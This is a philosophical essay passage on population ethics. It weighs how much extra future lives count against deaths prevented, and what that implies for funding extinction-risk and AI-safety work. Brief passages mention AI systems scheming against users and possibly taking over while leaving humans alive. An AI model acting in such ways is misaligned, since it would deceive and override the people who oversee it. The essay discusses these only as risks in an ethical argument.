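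Harsanyi's theorem supports consistent weights. McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, states it for a fixed population. Suppose that what is good for each person and what is good overall both follow expected utility theory, which values a gamble by averaging its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that we can compare different people's well-being, that it doesn't matter who has which life, and that an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody (the win-win principle). Then the better option is always the one with the greater sum of expected utilities.

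The theorem doesn't show that enough extra lives outweigh everything else. It allows each person's utility to have an upper limit, in which case the total for a fixed population has a limit too. UH's result requires assuming either that utility is unlimited or that we can keep adding people without reducing the weight each one gets. Under NUH's compromise, the second assumption is false.

The theorem also doesn't settle whether possible people belong in the sum, because it compares how good two options are for a person only if that person exists in both. McCarthy describes an extension to populations of different sizes, based on work by Broome and others. It assumes that adding a certain kind of life is neither good nor bad in any situation, and the result is a critical-level view. But the extended theorem doesn't fix the critical level. A low level leads to the repugnant conclusion, and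 a high one makes it bad to create people whose lives seem good. UH's view that possible people probably belong in the moral circle is therefore his own judgment and doesn't follow from the theorem.

A more serious problem with the compromise is that the value of a new life depends on how many unrelated people exist. In the 99% example, if we discovered a thousand happy people on a distant planet and counted them first, the next happy life on Earth would be worth about 1/23,000 as much as the first. A donor would need to know about alien populations, or how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, before deciding how much future lives matter. NUH could count only the lives that his own donations add, but then the value of a life would depend on whose money made it possible.

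The philosopher William MacAskill, working with Christian Tarsney, has proposed a more careful version of this idea, the Saturation View. It arranges all possible kinds of experience in a landscape, with similar ones close together. Each good experience lights its own spot and a small area around it, but every spot has a maximum brightness, so near-copies add less and less. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus the total from bad ones. The view avoids the repugnant conclusion because barely good experiences can light only a small part of the landscape, so no number of them can match a wide enough variety of excellent ones.

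MacAskill has a separate reason for valuing variety. He compares a vast population of very different people with excellent lives to one of the same size in which everyone is an identical copy of the happiest person in the first. The total and average views both prefer the copies, but he finds the varied world better. He admits, however, that he chose some of the theory's structure because it avoids the repugnant conclusion. The theory limits how much any one kind of experience can count, including suffering, so once a world contains enough of one kind of torment, more of the same hardly makes it worse. MacAskill calls the theory's implications for some very bad worlds "hard to stomach".

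On this view, distant people reduce the value of a new life only if their experiences are very similar to the new person's, so unrelated populations are a much smaller problem. But NUH gets only half of what he wanted, because the theory gives no priority to people who already exist.

### Refusing to have a theory

After losing the argument over his compromise, NUH decides he doesn't need a consistent theory of population to give money away well. Karnofsky notes that some philosophers defend this position, and points to moral particularism, the view that good moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles.

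He described a similar position in the 2023 interview that Wiblin and Harris published. When two options are alike, he wants the one that "helps more people more", much as anyone would choose more apples over fewer. He was less convinced that everything can be converted into a common unit like apples, which would mean there must be one answer to whether it is better to reduce malaria, help chickens on factory farms or raise the odds that many people will ever exist. He also thought the burden of proof was on the utilitarian. Even the most systematic theories rely on an inner sense of right and wrong to judge thought experiments, so he saw no reason to ignore that sense when the conclusion seems wrong.

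A donor without a theory still has to divide a limited budget. Every division reflects some view of how much extra lives matter compared with deaths prevented, even if the donor never puts a number on it, and those views may contradict each other. Someone who would pay a little to move from World A to B, from B to C, and then from C back to A would end up where they started with less money.

NUH can answer that real life rarely offers such a cycle. Some signatories of the joint statement similarly argue that theories which disagree about the repugnant conclusion may agree about every choice we can actually face. But reducing extinction risk is a real choice, and NUH and UH disagree about it. Refusing to pick a theory may be reasonable when all the available ones look wrong, but it doesn't give NUH a reason to think his preferred causes do more good.

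### Adding up an infinite universe

UH can keep the total view even though NUH refuses to pick a theory. Karnofsky's later objection makes the view hard to keep, because it implies that the view's totals are undefined if the universe might be infinite. He thinks we can't have impartiality, consistent rankings and the win-win principle all at once, and he would give up impartiality.

The best systematic alternative Karnofsky knows of is UDASSA, which gives each person a weight that depends on the length of the computer program needed to pick them out from everything else that exists. Longer programs mean smaller weights, which shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, which he admits is arbitrary.

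Wiblin found this very far from what had attracted him to impartial ethics. He compared the problem to induction, or expecting the future to resemble the past. We rely on induction even though nobody has fully explained why it works, so perhaps we can keep trying to help people impartially while we wait for a solution to the infinities. Karnofsky replied that induction has no good alternative, but that instead of being a utilitarian, one can be an ordinary person who tries to be good without a system.

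UH can answer more directly that a ranking meets Karnofsky's minimum condition for impartiality if swapping two people's positions, or making any finite number of such swaps, never changes how good the world is. Karnofsky's reordering of the people helped and harmed requires moving infinitely many people at once, which this weaker impartiality doesn't allow. Economists already study ways to rank infinite sequences of generations without relying on a total. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026), for example, investigates rankings that combine impartiality between generations with a weakened principle about gains.

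If an action helps a finite number of people and harms nobody, UH can then say that it makes the world better, even in an infinite universe. If it helps and harms infinitely many, he has to compare the benefits and harms in some order, perhaps by looking at larger and larger regions of space and time. The result would then depend on where people are, which is a real departure from the total view. But no individual would count for more than any other, as some do under UDASSA.

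## What the answer changes about reducing extinction risk

UH opens the dialogue by estimating that about 10^18 people will ever live if humanity avoids extinction and perhaps spreads across the galaxy. He gives that future a 1% chance, which makes 10^16 expected lives. A donor who cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million therefore adds an expected 100 million lives. For a donor working on today's problems, preventing 10,000 early deaths would be a very ambitious goal. UH concludes that anyone who chooses today's problems values one person alive now more than 10,000 future people.

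To see how little an extra life could be worth without changing UH's conclusion, let r be the exchange rate, or the value of one extra life as a fraction of the value of one death prevented. If we also count the 8 billion people alive today, a cut of size d in the risk of extinction is worth

d × (8 × 10^9 + r × 10^16) deaths prevented.

| Exchange rate r | Value of UH's cut of 1 in 100 million, in deaths prevented | Cut needed to match 10,000 deaths prevented |
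|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 1 in a trillion |
| 0.5 | 50 million | 1 in 500 billion |
| 0.2 | 20 million | 1 in 200 billion |
| 1/10,000 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 100 million |
| 1/1,000,000 | 180 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 0 | 80 | 1 in 800,000 |

UH's argument about dystopia implied that a good life is at least 1/99 as good as a terrible life is bad. If a terrible life is even a hundredth as bad as an early death, r reaches 1/10,000. But if NUH would accept only a one-in-a-million risk of dystopia, a terrible life would have to be 100 times as bad as an early death for r to reach that level.

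The formula assumes that every extra life has the same value. If each one were worth 1% less than the one before, as in one version of NUH's compromise, reducing extinction risk would be worth almost exactly the same as at r = 0.

### How much less is an extra life worth?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends a rate between 0 and 1, meaning that an extra life lived has some value but less than a death prevented. He objects that the total view treats saving a life and creating one as equally good, other things being equal, yet funding fertility treatment seems a poor substitute for funding bed nets that protect children from malaria.

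One explanation is that death is bad in itself, because it cuts short a person's plans. Chappell thinks this accounts for only a small part of the difference. If a painless death were terrible in itself, a short, happy life that ended in one could be worse than no life at all, which he finds hard to believe.

His main explanation is that we have two kinds of reasons to help. Undirected reasons favour more happy life, whoever gets to live it. Person-directed reasons favour helping particular people who exist already or will exist whatever we do. We have both kinds of reason to prevent a death, but only undirected reasons to create a life.

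Two cases suggest a higher rate. One doctor uses an artificial womb to create a baby for a woman who wants a child. Another saves a newborn from a painless death. The two mothers benefit equally, and the two children go on to have equally good lives. If it doesn't matter which doctor succeeds, r is 1, and anyone who would rather create two babies than save one newborn thinks r is above 0.5. Chappell replies that in retrospect we may have as much reason to be glad that a child was created as that a child was saved, but he thinks that at the time of the decision we should care especially about people who already exist. He would be most comfortable with a rate of around 0.5, but could easily be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

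In *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on AI risk, also valued creating a life less than saving one, but by less than a factor of 10. That puts r above 0.1, which would make UH's cut worth more than 10 million deaths prevented. Chappell accordingly thinks the case for protecting the long-run future doesn't depend on the total view. In the same conversation, Karnofsky doubted that anyone should convert extra lives into lives saved at all, which is similar to NUH's final position.

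### The case that counts only people alive today

At r = 0, UH's cut in extinction risk saves an expected 80 of the 8 billion people now alive, so preventing 10,000 deaths is far better. The two options would be equally good if the cut were 1 in 800,000. A cut of one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people, 8,000 times as many as the donor could hope to save by other means.

These figures count all deaths as equally bad. If the average person alive has 40 years left and a child saved from malaria has 60, counting years of life instead of deaths would make the cut in extinction risk needed to break even 50% larger, or about 1 in 530,000.

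If it costs $5,000 to prevent a death, $1 billion prevents 200,000 deaths. At r = 0, spending the $1 billion on extinction risk is better only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. That is 1/4,000 of the total risk if the total is 10%, or 1/400 if it is 1%. At r = 1, a reduction of 1 in 50 billion would be enough.

Whether to fund work on extinction risk therefore depends on population ethics when a donor can make only a tiny difference to the risk, but not when the donor can make a large one. This is why Karnofsky can be undecided about extra lives but convinced that AI risk is important. He thinks the risk is very large and very neglected, and that it would deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people it might affect. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can take the most promising projects.

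In July 2025, Karnofsky gave roughly even odds that things would go well if humanity stayed as reckless about AI as it was then (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, signed a statement in November 2026 about the severe risks of Anthropic's AI development.

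The chance of extinction can be below 50% even when the odds of a good outcome are even, because some bad outcomes leave people alive. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that AI systems might take over and still leave people alive, since letting humans have a nice life on Earth could require very little of them. At r = 0, such a takeover counts for much less than one that kills everybody. But the break-even figures are so low that the case holds even if the chance of extinction is only a small part of the total danger.

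Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have argued that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. As a rough calculation, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 340,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. At $10 million per life, which is in the range American agencies use to assess safety rules, that is worth $3.4 trillion, without counting foreigners or future generations. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin said Shulman thinks that people would value this work more if they agreed about how high the risk is, and that the philosophical arguments are weaker.

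Extra lives still affect which catastrophes deserve the most attention. Suppose a shelter could keep 10,000 people alive through a disaster that killed everyone else, and these survivors could eventually rebuild civilisation. If the disaster happens, the shelter is worth 10,000 lives at r = 0, and 10^16 lives at r = 1 with UH's figures.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about a similar question in 2014, as Muehlhauser and colleagues record. Karnofsky saw little point in distinguishing disasters that could kill everyone from others that would do unprecedented damage, because any of them might permanently knock humanity off course. Yudkowsky answered that a disaster with a 90% chance of doing so matters 90 times as much as one with a 1% chance. He is right if nearly all the value at stake lies in the future. If extra lives count for nothing, the two disasters are about equally bad as long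 as they kill the same number of people.

### Karnofsky's verdicts from 2014 to 2025

In *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014), Karnofsky accepted that most of the good we do may come from our effects on future generations. Without that belief, he would probably have favoured helping the world's poorest people. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that the number of people who could live in a colonised universe outweighs every present concern. Karnofsky saw no obvious flaw in this argument, but gave it only limited weight because he thought it relied too heavily on speculation about the distant future.

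He also denied that caring enormously about the future means a donor should work on catastrophic risks. In his view, people who took clear opportunities to do something useful, such as those who developed the steam engine, had a much better record of helping later generations than people who acted on theories about the far future. He called reducing global catastrophic risks a promising area for philanthropy, but did not think anyone could yet call it the most important one.

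Considering only the arguments in his dialogues, Karnofsky concluded in 2022 that he would spend a chunk of $1 billion on existential risk, but probably not most of it. He had separately argued for working on AI risk in his *Most Important Century* series, without relying on any unusual views about population ethics, and he found that case more convincing.

In 2023, Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that less than half of a large pool of money should follow the utilitarian worldview. He meant this as a way of dividing the money, and he explicitly refused to multiply each option's value by his confidence in the worldview behind it. Suppose a donor is 99% sure that extra lives are worth nothing and 1% sure that they are worth as much as deaths prevented. Multiplying values each extra life at 0.01 of a death prevented, which makes UH's cut in extinction risk worth about a million deaths prevented.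 A view the donor thinks is only 1% likely would then decide where all the money goes. Dividing the budget avoids this, but it leaves the donor without a single measure of how much good each option does.

Karnofsky nevertheless said in the same interview that "we should be mostly focused on AI risk — though not exclusively". He argued that we may be living through an extraordinary period of history, which should concern people whatever their philosophy. He also put some weight on the number of future people, but considered that argument less important.

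By the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky thought AI was probably the most important cause to work on, but not by orders of magnitude. He was unsure whether any particular project would do more good than harm. For example, research on detecting whether an AI is scheming against its users could draw people away from a better approach or make them think the problem is solved. It could also help a small group of humans control AI well enough to seize power.

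If a project has a 51% chance of lowering extinction risk by a certain amount and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected value is 2% of what it would be if success were certain. With these odds, at r = 0, the project would have to change the risk by 1 in 16,000 to match 10,000 deaths prevented. At r = 1, UH's cut in risk would still be worth 2 million deaths prevented. The odds would have to be about 50.005 to 49.995 to reduce that to 10,000.

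Karnofsky thinks the odds that a project helps rather than harms are closer to even than 51 to 49 when we judge it by its effects over billions of years, and he includes giving out bed nets in this. He finds odds of 60 to 40 more reasonable for effects over the next few decades. The case for reducing extinction risk that counts only living people therefore has an advantage besides its modest ethics, because donors have a better chance of knowing whether they are helping.

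Karnofsky has a conflict of interest in judging AI work. He works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, who is its president and a co-founder.

### Are there really 10^16 expected future lives?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that calculations like UH's greatly inflate the value of reducing extinction risk, partly because they neglect the risks humanity would still face in later centuries. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century and humanity survives this one, it will survive only four more on average. At 10 billion births per century, that is 40 billion future lives instead of 10^16. If the risk is 1% per century, the average is 99 more centuries and about 10^12 lives.

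Even at r = 1, UH's cut would then be worth 480 deaths prevented in the first case and 9,980 in the second, both less than the 10,000 he compares it to. Surviving any one danger is therefore worth less the more dangerous we expect the world to remain. The question in the dialogue's title also becomes much less important. On UH's figures, a cut in extinction risk is worth over a million times as much at r = 1 as at r = 0, but with a constant 20% risk it is worth only six times as much.

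UH can reply that the danger may not last. If humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, it may become much safer, and even a small chance of this makes the expected number of future people enormous. But the later risk would have to be extremely low. At 10 billion births per century, it would take 100 million centuries to reach 10^18 people. For humanity to have even a 1% chance of lasting that long, the average risk would have to be below about 1 in 20 million per century. Settling other planets would help, because more people could live at once and a single disaster would be less likely to kill them all. UH needs evidence that risk this low is possible, and his 1% is an assumption. Thorstad's objection doesn't affect the benefit to people alive today, 80 million of whom would be saved in expectation by cutting the risk by one percentage point.

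### How much should a thought experiment count?

Karnofsky asks readers to consider extra lives apart from everything else, but this leaves open how much the answer should matter in practice. Suppose research proved that green objects make people slightly calmer than red ones. It would still be silly for charities to start painting everything green, because the benefit would be tiny and people also enjoy variety. We can roughly compare that benefit with other considerations, but nobody has a similar way to weigh thought experiments about possible people against the conviction that children dying now come first.

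The objection hardly matters to someone who can cut extinction risk by a percentage point, since the choice is the same whether r is 0 or 1, but it is serious for someone who can cut the risk by only 1 in 100 million. UH could multiply his conclusion by a small weight and still win the argument, but that assumes the weight belongs in the calculation. Karnofsky's decision to divide the money is one way to act without settling this question.

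### Would counting only the living favour faster AI?

Population ethics can matter a great deal even when the risk of extinction is large, if reducing that risk would let many people alive today die. Suppose that advanced AI might cause extinction but would otherwise quickly cure most diseases and stop ageing. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay could mean roughly that many deaths that AI would have prevented. Counting only people alive today (r = 0) has the awkward consequence that the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. At r = 1 and with UH's figures, a cut of 6 in a billion would be enough.

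Bostrom considers this problem in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only the interests of existing people. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 if its development went well. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe was below 97%, which is also the limit in Bostrom's simplest model.

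That model leaves out how the benefits are distributed and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their fiftieth. Bostrom then includes the declining value of later years, along with progress in safety, and still finds that high risks are often worth accepting. In many of these cases, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

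In the discussion below *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that the ethical view behind his calculations is correct, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects the case for speed in present circumstances as "abhorrent". He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

The 97% limit comes from comparing a launch now with no launch, but people can also launch later, when it is safer. If a ten-year delay would lower the risk from 30% to 15%, it would save an expected 1.2 billion of the people alive today and lead to about 600 million deaths, so the delay would be worthwhile even at r = 0. It would be better if people could use safer, less capable AI to develop some of the cures in the meantime. Safety research that causes no delay doesn't involve this trade-off.

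A delay that lowered the risk by only half a percentage point per year would fail the same test. Someone who doesn't count extra lives as a benefit could still support it if they agree with Frick that humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake, but they would have to think this value was worth many millions of present lives.
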